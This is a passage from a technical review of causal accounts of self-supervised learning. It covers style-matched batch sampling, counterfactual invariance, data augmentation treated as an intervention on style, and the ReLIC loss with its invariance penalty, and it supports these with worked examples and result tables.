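Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that no single graph describes all of self-supervised training. They call one of the two views of a photograph the anchor, and treat it as a label y and each batch as a separate classification task with one class per photograph. The anchor and an unobserved style variable s generate the other view, x = F(s, y) + noise. This mechanism is fixed, but the link between s and y varies. In a set of coloured digits, colour may correlate with the digit, so the images within a batch differ in colour. In a set of photographs, cartoons and sketches, one batch may share one style and the next batch another. The description also covers masked autoencoders, which hide parts of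 an image and reconstruct them, with the complete image as the anchor.

They claim that a network trained this way will use style to match views. Their proof reduces matching to a yes-or-no question, whether a view belongs to a given anchor. Let a be the evidence from the anchor's own features, b the evidence from style (both positive if they favour "yes"), and p the probability that style points to the same answer as the anchor. With normally distributed features, the log odds of "yes" are

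$$2a + \log \frac{p\,e^{b} + (1-p)\,e^{-b}}{p\,e^{-b} + (1-p)\,e^{b}}.$$

The second term vanishes for every *b* only when *p* = 1/2. Otherwise the best predictor uses style. Qiang and colleagues conclude from their calculation that style gets no weight when pairs are easy to distinguish and some weight when they are hard. The formula suggests a weaker claim, that easy pairs make *a* so large that style rarely changes the answer. Either way, their proposition that the trained model *will* use style is stronger than their proof supports.

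Their remedy is to train on batches in which the anchor and style are independent:

$$p(x, y, s) = p(x \mid y, s)\,p(y)\,p(s).$$

They call this a post-intervention distribution. It has the independence that the ReLIC graph assumes, but here that independence has to be built into the batches.

#### The minimax theorem

Qiang and colleagues prove that a predictor trained on such a distribution is minimax optimal, meaning that its loss in its worst environment is as low as possible. The environments may link anchor and style in any way, but all share the mechanism p(x | y, s). The theorem closely follows one for labelled data by Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*. The main step of the proof shows that in any environment e

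$$L^e\big(p^*(y \mid x)\big) = L^e(\text{guessing}) - E_{p^e(y,s)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(x \mid y, s)\,\big\|\,p^*(x \mid s)\,\big],$$

where p\* is the post-intervention distribution and L the average log loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so the predictor never does worse than guessing.

The rest of the theorem depends on assuming that every predictor trained where anchor and style are linked does worse than guessing in some environment. Wang, Saxon and colleagues state this as a condition of their theorem, while Qiang and colleagues introduce it in the proof. It amounts to assuming that the link can reverse strongly enough to make these predictors fail, so the earlier objection that the worst case may never occur applies here too.

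The equation above also requires y and s to be independent given x, but x is a collider, and conditioning on a collider usually makes its causes dependent. Qiang and colleagues therefore assume that F is invertible, so that both the anchor and style can be recovered from x, up to noise. If x determines both, then once x is known, neither adds information about the other.

The camera that records only a sum shows why this assumption matters. Light and animal are independent in its training data, so the data already follow a post-intervention distribution. When 80% of the pictures are bright, the best predictor assigns a 20% probability to a camel if the reading is 1. At a site where the light is always dim, every camel produces a reading of 1. The average log loss there is 0.80, against 0.69 for guessing, so the guarantee fails. Real views are also unlikely to satisfy the assumption fully.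 For example, two random crops of a photograph show different parts of it, and one crop rarely determines the other.

#### Matching pictures by style

The first of the sampling method's two stages trains a variational autoencoder to estimate the style of each pair of views. This network compresses data into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the data from them. Qiang and colleagues prove that the model's parameters are unique up to a linear transformation if the batches vary enough. They acknowledge that this identifies style only if the distribution of style given the anchor belongs to an exponential family, as they assume.

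The second stage computes a propensity score for each pair. The score lists how probable each anchor is given the pair's style. The method draws one pair at random and fills the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest. In the cows-and-camels collection, this might produce a batch in which every animal stands on grass. Grass then doesn't help to match the views, so the network has to use the animals. A brute-force search compares every picture with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

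If matched examples had exactly equal scores, the batch would follow a post-intervention distribution. Wang, Saxon and colleagues, who use the same kind of matching with real labels, consider exact matches unlikely. They describe a trade-off in which adding more matches per example weakens the link between a feature such as colour and the label, but makes the matches worse. Suppose there are ten labels and a colour indicates one of them 90% of the time. Adding one perfect match with a different label for each example reduces that share to 46%. Adding five reduces it to 16%, and adding nine, one for each other label, reduces it to 10%, which removes the link.

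Qiang and colleagues tested the method with several ways of training. For SimCLR the accuracies were:

| Test | Random batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear evaluation | 70.5% | 73.7% |
| Paintings, after training on photographs, cartoons and sketches | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| Water and land birds, changed backgrounds, average | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| The same, worst group | 19.2% | 24.9% |
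| Ten coloured digits, colours reversed | 12.7% | 23.5% |

BYOL improved on the paintings, and masked autoencoders improved on the birds and digits by similar amounts. The autoencoder's extra training doesn't seem to explain the gains, because SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy fell slightly when it started from the autoencoder's weights.

The improvements are consistent, but the better method still classifies only a quarter of the worst group of birds correctly, even though there are only two classes. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about matching views rather than classifying birds, but it suggests that the network still relies heavily on backgrounds. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the gain on ordinary ImageNet, where the link between style and label doesn't change. Training on batches of pictures with similar styles is harder than training on random batches, and that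 alone might improve a representation.

### Whether the label causes the input

In the ReLIC graph content causes the target, and in the graph of Qiang and colleagues the anchor, which plays the part of the label, causes the input. The difference looks harmless, but it determines which statistical property an invariant predictor has. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work this out for text. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, and X(z) the input as it would have been with Z set to z and all else equal. *Counterfactual invariance* requires a predictor f to give the same answer whichever value Z takes:

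$$f(X(z')) = f(X(z)) \quad \text{whatever } z \text{ and } z' \text{ are},$$

apart from cases of probability zero. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, for example, should leave the predicted sentiment as it was. This is stricter than the invariance in ReLIC, which concerns a distribution. Here the prediction for each individual example must stay put.

Ordinary data doesn't include both versions of an example, so Veitch and colleagues look for properties that every counterfactually invariant predictor must have in such data. If the label causes the input, f(X) must be independent of Z *among examples with the same label*. If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, f(X) must be independent of Z *overall*.

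The cow and camel example shows why choosing the right condition matters. Suppose the label causes the image, 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on grass, and a predictor uses only shape, which is right 80% of the time. It answers "cow" for 80% of cows whether they stand on grass or sand, so the first condition holds. But it answers "cow" for 74% of all pictures with grass and 26% of all pictures with sand, because more of the animals on grass are cows. Forcing those two figures to be equal would penalise a predictor that already ignores the ground.

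The problem is reversed when the input causes the label. For example, site users vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the review's sentiment should not affect the prediction. Suppose books attract both more positive reviews and more generous voters. The amount of detail in a review may be unrelated to its sentiment overall, but among reviews with many helpful votes, the negative ones probably needed more detail to earn them. Requiring independence within each label would then penalise a predictor that uses only detail. The ReLIC graph does not require a choice between the two conditions, because nothing links style to the target and content satisfies both.

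Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one test, where the review score was a cause of the text, they marked the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to carry a signal related to the score. After they switched the marks, the prediction changed for 1.4% of reviews with the right penalty and at least 2.8% with the wrong one, which also reduced accuracy. In another test, where the product category caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty at all. The right penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed, but somewhat lower accuracy when the link stayed the same.

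Even with the right graph, counterfactual invariance isn't always desirable. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and therefore more helpful review. Length is then a real cause of the helpfulness votes, but an invariant predictor has to ignore length because sentiment affects it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance, but their proof requires further conditions, mainly that features like length add no information about the label.

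### What data can reveal about the graph

The independence of style and label is easy to test in a dataset that records both. If 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels stand on grass, the ReLIC graph cannot hold with the ground as style.

The same photographs do fit the graph, however, if style is defined as whether the ground is the usual one for the animal. That is true of 90% of cows and 90% of camels, so style is then independent of the animal. Such a redefinition is always possible for the graph of von Kügelgen and colleagues, because one can use the random term $u_s$ as style and treat the original style's dependence on content as part of how content produces the image. The two descriptions predict the same photographs but differ about interventions. Pasting grass under every animal sets style to a single value if style is the type of ground, but to different values for cows and camels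 if style is whether the ground is usual.

Data from several sources can narrow the options, but only with further assumptions. Timilsina and colleagues explain that when no two pictures are known to share their content, a model can reproduce every source's distribution and still mix up content and style. Earlier work ruled this out by assuming that content and style are independent or affect different parts of the data. Timilsina and colleagues assume instead that small changes in content and small changes in style move an image in perpendicular directions. The causal direction between label and input also has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. In one dataset Veitch and colleagues used, for example, annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it.

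Knowing the graph still doesn't make invariance testable. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with two binary variables. Suppose a predictor answers "cow" for half the pictures with grass and half the pictures with sand. It might ignore the ground, or it might answer "cow" for half the pictures only if the ground were grass and for the other half only if it were sand, so that changing the ground would reverse every answer. Both cases, and infinitely many mixtures of them, produce the same data, but the predictor is invariant only in the first. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences puts any lower limit on how often a predictor's answer would stay the same under such a change, so testing for independence can rule out invariance but can't establish it.

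They also prove that when all variables are discrete, the only counterfactually invariant functions in almost every causal model are functions of variables that Z does not affect. Light affects every part of a photograph, so in a typical model of this kind only a constant function would be counterfactually invariant. Computing content from an image therefore depends on images being an exception, with content that can be recovered exactly whatever the style. This is the invertibility assumption, which von Kügelgen and colleagues also make.

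Pairs of examples that differ only in style avoid part of this problem, because we can check whether the prediction changes between them. Veitch and colleagues note that training on such pairs enforces counterfactual invariance directly, but that the pairs are hard to produce for text.

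## Data augmentation as a simulated intervention

Pairs that differ only in style seem easy to make for images, because a computer can recolour or crop any photograph. ReLIC relies on this, because nobody can set the hidden style directly. Mitrovic and colleagues let each augmentation *a* stand for an intervention that sets style to some value $s_a$:

$$do(a) := do(S = s_a).$$

The program only edits pixels and never uses the value $s_a$, so the claim that these edits amount to setting a hidden variable needs an argument.

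### Editing the picture and changing the scene

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, point out that a real intervention on the landscape would mean physically moving a cow to a desert. An edit can replace this if editing the finished picture gives the same result as changing the scene and then taking the picture. If *f* is the process that turns content *c* and style *s* into a picture, the condition is

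$$\mathrm{aug}(f(c, s)) = f(c, s'),$$

with a new style s′ and the same content on both sides. They call it intervention-augmentation equivariance. Rotating a picture by 30° nearly satisfies it, because tilting the camera by 30° would have given the same picture except at the corners. Shifting a picture sideways is less exact. A camera that really moved would have seen slightly more of one side of the cow and less of the other.

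Even when the condition holds, most augmentations shift style rather than set it. Suppose hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with grass at 100° and sand at 40°. Adding 90° to every picture's hue gives 190° and 130°, which are just as easy to tell apart. A random shift of up to 20° either way spreads grass over 80° to 120° and sand over 20° to 60°, which still don't overlap. The new hue is independent of the old one only if the random shift covers the whole circle. Weak augmentations leave much of the original style in place, and a network can still use it to match two views, even though the notation do(S = $s_a$) suggests that every picture ends up with the same style.

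Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe augmentation as a soft intervention for this reason, and read each augmented picture as a counterfactual. In their model, where $s = f_s(c, u_s)$, the counterfactual keeps the content and the random term $u_s$ of one particular photograph, replaces the rule for style with another that has some randomness $u_A$ of its own, and generates the picture again:

$$\tilde s = \tilde f_s(c, u_s, u_A), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s).$$

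An altered picture shows the same cow at the same moment, as it would have looked in another light. An intervention on a whole collection is less specific. If farmers repainted their pastures, we would learn the distribution of pictures of cows on painted ground, but not how any earlier photograph would have looked with that ground. Ilse and colleagues connect the two by noting that training uses many altered copies of each picture, and that averaging over these individual counterfactuals gives the distribution under the intervention.

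Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, analyze data augmentation as an intervention without using counterfactuals. They study regression problems in which the input X causes the outcome through a function *h*, and a hidden variable affects both. They assume only that the augmentation *g* doesn't change the value of *h*, that is, h(gx) = h(x). The augmented data then have exactly the distribution that would result if the mechanism that generates X were followed by *g*. So every such augmentation is a soft intervention, though not necessarily a useful one.

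Suppose an outcome is Y = X₁ + C, where C is hidden and independent of X₁. A second input, X₂ = C + noise, reflects C but does not affect Y. C and the noise each have variance 1. Regression still gives X₂ a weight of 1/2. If an augmentation adds further noise of variance 8 to X₂, the weight drops to 1/10. Adding noise to an unrelated third input would be equally valid but would not reduce this weight. Akbar and colleagues prove the general result for linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data. The augmentation never worsens the estimate of the input's effect, and it improves the estimate exactly when it disturbs the input along a direction that carries the spurious association.

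### The choice of augmentations defines style

Mitrovic and colleagues concede in a footnote that, since nobody knows content and style in advance, choosing the augmentations implicitly decides which is which. If the augmentations change colour, for example, then colour counts as style, and whatever they leave unchanged counts as content.

Defining content as whatever augmentations leave unchanged makes the assumption that augmentations preserve content true by definition. But the argument also defines content as the part of the hidden causes that the targets depend on, and the two definitions may not agree. For example, a network trained on randomly recoloured photographs of skin may treat redness as style even if redness is the symptom. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution in medical imaging.

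The two definitions agree only if the edits preserve everything the targets depend on and vary every style that could cause prediction errors. The variation must also resemble the shifts that occur when the network is used.

### Crops that change the object

Cropping is the standard augmentation for photographs, and it can change what a photograph shows. The usual version, random resized crop, keeps a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image's area and resizes it. A crop that keeps 8% of a car photograph may show only a wheel, but it is still labeled "car".

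Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) reported in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that data augmentation can reduce accuracy on individual classes while raising average accuracy. The damage can also carry over to a new task. They trained a network on ImageNet and then used it on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Using random crops in the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

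When only the classes that benefit from augmentation were augmented, the others still lost accuracy. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Augmenting pictures of cars can produce pictures of wheels labelled "car", and a network trained on many of these will call a wheel a car, whatever the designer does to the pictures in the "wheel" class. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the augmentation of classes that were getting more false positives and raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

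Kirichenko and colleagues also show that much of the reported harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Many images fit several classes, but the original labels allow only one. With the original labels, accuracy for barn spiders fell from 63% with mild cropping to 47% with the strongest. When they instead accepted any label that human annotators had judged correct, the strongest cropping was the best setting for barn spiders. The average loss across the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5% to 1%. Some real harm remains, since 37 of the thousand classes still lost more than 4%, though none lost more than 11%.

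These networks were trained with labels. Instance discrimination uses no labels, but it treats two crops of one photograph as a positive pair, so the network may have to match a wheel with a bonnet. If a later task needs to tell wheels from cars, matching them is the same mistake as labelling a crop of a wheel "car".

### Changing hidden factors directly

Real photographs don't come with a record of their hidden causes, so it is hard to see how an augmentation affects each cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-generated images. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a cow, under a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. Ten numbers describe the object's position and rotation, the spotlight's position, and the hues of the object, spotlight and background. The object's properties depend on other factors.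 For example, hares tend to match the colours around them.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues controlled the renderer, so they could produce the second view of a scene either by editing the finished image, as in ordinary practice, or by changing a hidden factor and rendering the scene again, which is a true intervention on style. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE on each kind of pair and tested how well its eight-dimensional output predicted each factor. A score of 1 means the output determines the factor, and 0 means it contains no usable information about it.

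| How the views differ | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Positions changed directly | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
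| Positions and hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Changing the hidden factors directly always preserved the object class, but image edits did so reliably only in combination. With small crops alone, the class score was 0.14, no better than guessing among seven objects. The encoder had learned only the background colour, because two crops of one image nearly always share it and matching colours is enough to solve the training task. Adding colour distortion removed that shortcut and raised the class score to 1.00.

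The object class never changes between two views, so the encoder should have kept it in every row, according to the theory. Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer several explanations for why it didn't. The hidden factors give each background a single hue, but colour distortion produces colour combinations that the renderer could never make. Such edits add variation of their own, and the encoder can use whatever stays constant within that variation instead of the class. Edits also tend to change several factors together, in a correlated way, which may violate a condition of their theorem. For example, rotating an image both turns and moves the object.

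"Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style" concludes that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content. The paper's results table doesn't quite support that. The spotlight's position is independent of the object's class, so an encoder that kept only class could not predict it, yet the encoder's output predicts it with a score of 0.93. When positions were changed directly instead of by cropping, the score was close to zero. Cropping therefore did not simulate an intervention on the spotlight's position, even though it worked very well for recognising the object.

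The same comparison on a dataset of over a million real images, in which a robotic arm moves objects, gave broadly similar results.

### Styles that the pairs leave out

Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed set of augmentations can generate every style, and recommend large and diverse sets. Ilse and colleagues simulated augmentation that misses some styles. Their data had five style variables that correlated with the target in training but not in the test, and five useful variables that the target caused. Randomising all five style variables gave the same test error as a regression that excluded them, and randomising fewer gave a larger error. They also randomised some of the useful variables to simulate a mistake in choosing augmentations. As long as they randomised at least three style variables as well, the test error was still lower than without augmentation. An imperfect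 augmentation can therefore be worth using if it removes more misleading than useful information.

In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026) study what a model can learn from a limited number of imperfect invariant pairs. They call two inputs an invariant pair if the inputs share everything relevant to the task, such as one bird against two backgrounds. A pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, and their method finds the few directions in which these lists differ most within pairs. It removes those directions from the data, then fits an ordinary linear classifier to what is left.

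Their experiment with composite pictures of cars shows the danger of incomplete coverage. In training, both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. The learner gets 256 pairs, which all vary the background, all vary the second object, or are split evenly between the two.

| Pairs | Accuracy, background link changed | Accuracy, object link changed | Accuracy, worst group |
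|---|---|---|---|
| None used | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

With background pairs alone, accuracy under a change of object was lower than with no pairs, probably because the classifier relied more on one shortcut when it could not use the other. An augmentation that removes one spurious cue can therefore make a network more vulnerable to the spurious cues that remain.

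Noise causes a different problem. If a bird's pose changes slightly along with the background, the pairs also differ in directions that are useful for recognising the bird. Let *k* be the number of pairs, *d* the number of features, σ² the variance of this noise, and *g* the amount of variation along the style direction that the pairs vary least. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, and given enough pairs, the part of the error bound that comes from estimating the directions is proportional to

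$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{g}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{g}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

Halving this term requires four times as many pairs. If σ²/g falls from 1 to 0.01, the bracket falls from 2 to 0.11, and achieving the same improvement by adding pairs would require about 330 times as many. The weakest style direction sets *g*, so thousands of pairs that vary the background strongly but the lighting barely at all make a poor dataset. The learner must also choose how many directions to remove. If it removes too few, any predictor that uses the remaining style can still fail under some shift, and if it removes too many, it may lose useful information.

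Bai and colleagues compare removing directions with a consistency penalty, which discourages different predictions within a pair, much like Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's method. The penalty acts on every direction in which the pairs differ, including those in which they differ only through noise. On coloured digits whose colours were reversed in the test, ordinary training on the pretrained features reached 17.0% accuracy. With 256 pairs that showed a digit in both colours, the penalty raised accuracy to 57.2% and removing directions raised it to 67.9%. In a version with artificial noise, the penalty was competitive when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs it reached 71.4%, compared with 80.0% for removing directions. For the coloured-digit comparison, Bai and colleagues chose each method's settings using held-out colour environments, information a self-supervised learner would not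 normally have.

### Variation that matters in use

The background of an image can both mislead a predictor and help it. Ecologists use fixed cameras to identify wild animals, and a model that works on the training cameras often fails on new ones. The exact arrangement of trees in front of one camera is useless at other cameras. But a savanna background makes an elephant more likely at any camera, and the habitat can be decisive when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

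*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates features that vary between places into those that stay predictive in new places and those that don't. A *generic* augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, changes neither kind, while a *domain-invariant* augmentation randomises both. The paper proposes *targeted* augmentation, which randomises only the features that don't stay predictive.

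They compare the three in a linear model with unlimited data from each of *D* training places. Let *p* be the number of place-dependent features and *B* the extra error from ignoring all of them. Training without augmentation, or with a generic one, has an expected extra error of at least

$$B\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

when *D* is smaller than *p*. In their simulations there were 5 useful and 500 misleading features, so with 50 places this is 90% of *B*. Domain-invariant augmentation costs exactly *B*, however many places the data come from. With targeted augmentation and enough places, the extra error shrinks roughly like (log D)/D, because the learner only has to work out the few useful features.

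For the wildlife cameras, the targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it only onto backgrounds from cameras that have also recorded that species. For tumour detection, it varies the colour of the stain on tissue slides, which differs between hospitals. For bird calls, it mixes each call into other recordings from the same region. The scores below for new cameras and microphones are macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every species equally. The score for new hospitals is accuracy.

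| Test | Best alternative method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tumours, new hospitals | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Bird calls, new microphones | 31.8% | 37.8% |

Gao and colleagues then removed the restriction on backgrounds. Pasting animals onto any background scored 34.7%, and mixing bird calls into recordings from any region scored 33.7%. Both are worse than the targeted versions but better than no augmentation (30.2% and 27.8%). So discarding the habitat lowers the score, but by less than leaving the misleading details in place.

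This evidence supports choosing augmentations with knowledge of the shift, which is awkward for a method meant to prepare for unknown tasks. The camera version requires each picture's species label and an outline of the animal. The gains are also smaller when the starting model is better. For CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, targeted augmentation raised accuracy on new hospitals from 96.0% to 97.1%.

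### Selecting augmentations automatically

Ilse and colleagues propose a way to choose augmentations from a list using data from several sources. They train a classifier to predict each picture's source while applying one augmentation at a time, and keep the augmentations that make its predictions least accurate. The procedure selected rotation for digits rotated by different angles, and changes of hue and shifts of position for the coloured digits. For photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it selected four changes of colour. They then trained ordinary classifiers with the selected augmentations and tested them on a source left out of training.

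| Test | No augmentation | Selected augmentations | All augmentations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The coloured digits come from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where no invariant predictor can exceed 75% accuracy. Ordinary training with randomised hue comes within a percentage point of that limit and beats the 66.9% achieved by invariant risk minimization. But hue randomisation was already on the list of candidate augmentations, whereas invariant risk minimization had to learn from the data that colour was unreliable.

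In two of the three tests, using every augmentation on the list gave lower accuracy than using none. Random rotation was especially harmful for the photographs and drawings. Rotating a picture of a horse preserves its label, but horses and people are usually upright, so rotation removes a cue that a network can use. Ilse and colleagues conclude that a good augmentation must do more than preserve the label.

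Akbar and colleagues, by contrast, advise using outcome-invariant augmentations generously, since these do no harm in the worst case. The two positions are compatible because they concern different causal graphs and use different measures. Akbar and colleagues measure how well a linear model recovers the input's effect on the outcome. In the graph of Ilse and colleagues, the label causes the picture, so being upright is a stable effect of the label, and randomising it removes evidence that would have stayed reliable in the test.

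The selection procedure checks whether an augmentation hides the source of a picture, but not whether it also hides the animal. Painting every picture black would get the best possible score, so somebody still has to draw up a sensible list of augmentations to choose from.

### Learning from actual interventions

If simulated interventions are this unreliable, data from real ones should be valuable. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) study how much of this data a learner needs. Their main test uses points in a plane, arranged like the twisted blades of a windmill. A binary variable, A, determines a point's blade, and a second binary variable, B, determines its distance from the centre. In ordinary data, B always equals A, so a network can infer A from the distance, which is easier than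 learning the shape of the blades. In interventional data, a coin flip sets B.

The method uses the fact that the intervention makes A and B independent. The network computes a separate representation of each variable, and a penalty applied only to the interventional examples discourages statistical dependence between the two representations. The table shows how accurately each method predicted A after an intervention on B, for different shares of interventional examples among the 40,000 used for training. Rebalancing means giving interventional and observational data equal influence.

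| Method | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.2% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| With rebalancing | 70.2% | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| With rebalancing and the independence penalty | 78.4% | 86.4% | 88.5% |

The network trained with the penalty did better with 1% interventional data than the ordinarily trained network did with 50%. Sreekumar and Boddeti's analysis of a linear version shows why adding such data is not enough by itself. The best-fitting model's weight on the misleading variable contains the factor 1 − β, where β is the interventional share of the data, so the weight is zero only if all the data are interventional. Adding altered copies was also not enough in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiment with compressed photographs.

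The method requires knowing which variable someone set and what normally causes it. It also needs enough interventional data. In one comparison on a five-variable test, the penalty raised accuracy from about 80% to 95% when such data made up half the training set, but gave no clear benefit at 10% or less. None of these experiments involved a physical intervention. For photographs of faces, Sreekumar and Boddeti simulated one by selecting pictures in which smiling and gender were unrelated. That works only if such pictures already exist and somebody has labelled both attributes.

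An augmentation program, on the other hand, always knows what it changed, because it drew the angle or the hue itself. Akbar and colleagues make use of these values in a second method. The outcome is independent of the random draw G, so they add a term to the loss that compares the outcome with the average prediction for each draw. For squared error this term is

$$E\big[(Y - E[h(X) \mid G])^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + E\big[(E[h(X) \mid G] - E[Y])^2\big],$$

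where *h* is now the learned predictor and X the augmented input. The first part is constant, so the term penalises predictions whose average changes with the augmentation. In their linear model, this is equivalent to training against the most damaging augmentation within a set limit, and it estimates the input's effect at least as well as augmentation alone.

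## The training objective and its invariance penalty

Akbar and colleagues add a loss term that penalises changes in the average prediction under different augmentations, while ReLIC's added term compares the predictions for each photograph separately.

### From augmented views to a loss

ReLIC trains on instance discrimination, so the proxy label $Y^R$ of photograph $x_i$ is its index i. Each prediction uses a pair of augmentations, $a_{lk} = (a_l, a_k)$. The first alters the photograph the network has to identify, and the second alters all the candidates. The encoder f maps the altered photograph to $f(x_i^{a_l})$, and the target encoder h maps each altered candidate to $h(x_m^{a_k})$. The target encoder is either f itself or a copy whose weights are a running average of f's recent weights.

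A small network g, the critic, then processes both outputs. The similarity score is the inner product

$$\phi\big(f(x_i^{a_l}), h(x_m^{a_k})\big) = \big\langle g(f(x_i^{a_l})),\, g(h(x_m^{a_k})) \big\rangle .$$

A softmax with temperature τ turns the scores for M candidates into probabilities:

$$p^{do(a_{lk})}(Y^R = j \mid f(x_i)) = \frac{\exp\big(\phi(f(x_i^{a_l}), h(x_j^{a_k}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp\big(\phi(f(x_i^{a_l}), h(x_m^{a_k}))/\tau\big)} .$$

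Mitrovic and colleagues write do($a_{lk}$) because the pair stands in for an intervention on style. A second pair of augmentations, $a_{qt}$, gives a second list of probabilities for the same photograph and the same candidates. The loss for N photographs is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a_{lk}} \log p^{do(a_{lk})}(Y^R = i \mid f(x_i)) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a_{lk},\,a_{qt}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{do(a_{lk})},\, p^{do(a_{qt})}\big).$$

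The first part is the contrastive term, with the same form as InfoNCE. The second is the invariance penalty, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists, multiplied by a weight α that the designer chooses. Mitrovic and colleagues start from a constrained problem in which the divergence may not exceed a limit ρ, then replace this limit with the weighted penalty.

The follow-up paper *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) includes the training code, which is simpler than one might expect from the notation. It uses only two views of each photograph. The first view serves as the query and the second as the candidate, and then they swap roles, so the second pair of augmentations is the first in reverse order. The code also stops gradients through one part of the divergence, which leaves the divergence's value unchanged but prevents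 degenerate solutions.

### An example with three candidates

Suppose the network has to identify a photograph of a cow on grass. The candidates are that photograph, a cow on sand and a camel on grass. Under one pair of augmentations the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and under the other they are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The contrastive losses are −log 0.7 = 0.357 and −log 0.5 = 0.693. The divergence is

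$$0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085,$$

or 0.092 with the two lists in the opposite order. With α = 1 and the first order only, the total is 1.135.

Almost all of the 0.085 comes from the first candidate. If we only consider whether the network picks the right photograph, the two lists reduce to (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), and their divergence is 0.082. The remaining 0.003 comes from how each list divides the leftover probability between the two wrong candidates.

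The contrastive term does not depend on that division. Suppose the second list were (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) instead. Both contrastive losses would be 0.357, but the divergence would be 0.069, so the penalty would push the two lists together. The lists could differ in this way if the first augmentation removed the colours, so that the network rated the other cow as more similar than the camel on grass, while the second left the grass green, so that it rated the camel as more similar.

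The penalty doesn't favour the list based on the animal, though. If the grass is recognisable in both views, the network can output (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for both, and the penalty is zero. It is also zero when both lists are (1, 0, 0), even if the network identified the photograph by its background, and when both are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as they would be for a collapsed encoder. So the penalty only discourages the network from using features that the augmentations change.

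### What the penalty does in training

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CO2*, measured the effect of a nearly identical penalty, but their reasons for using it were not causal. They objected that instance discrimination treats every other photograph as equally wrong, even if it shows the same kind of animal. To address this, they borrowed from semi-supervised learning the idea that a model should give similar predictions for altered versions of an unlabelled example. Their penalty leaves out the right candidate and compares only the probabilities of the wrong ones, rescaled to add up to one. In the first example above, with the temperature unchanged, it compares (0.67, 0.33) with (0.60, 0.40), which gives a divergence of about 0.01.

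A small network was trained on a hundred ImageNet classes with and without the penalty. With the contrastive term alone, the divergence jumped early in training, then declined but stayed relatively high, so the contrastive term doesn't remove the disagreement between views by itself. With the penalty, the divergence stayed low throughout. Adding the penalty also reduced the share of photographs the network identified correctly from 97.57% to 95.26%, but raised accuracy under linear evaluation from 63.6% to 69.2%.

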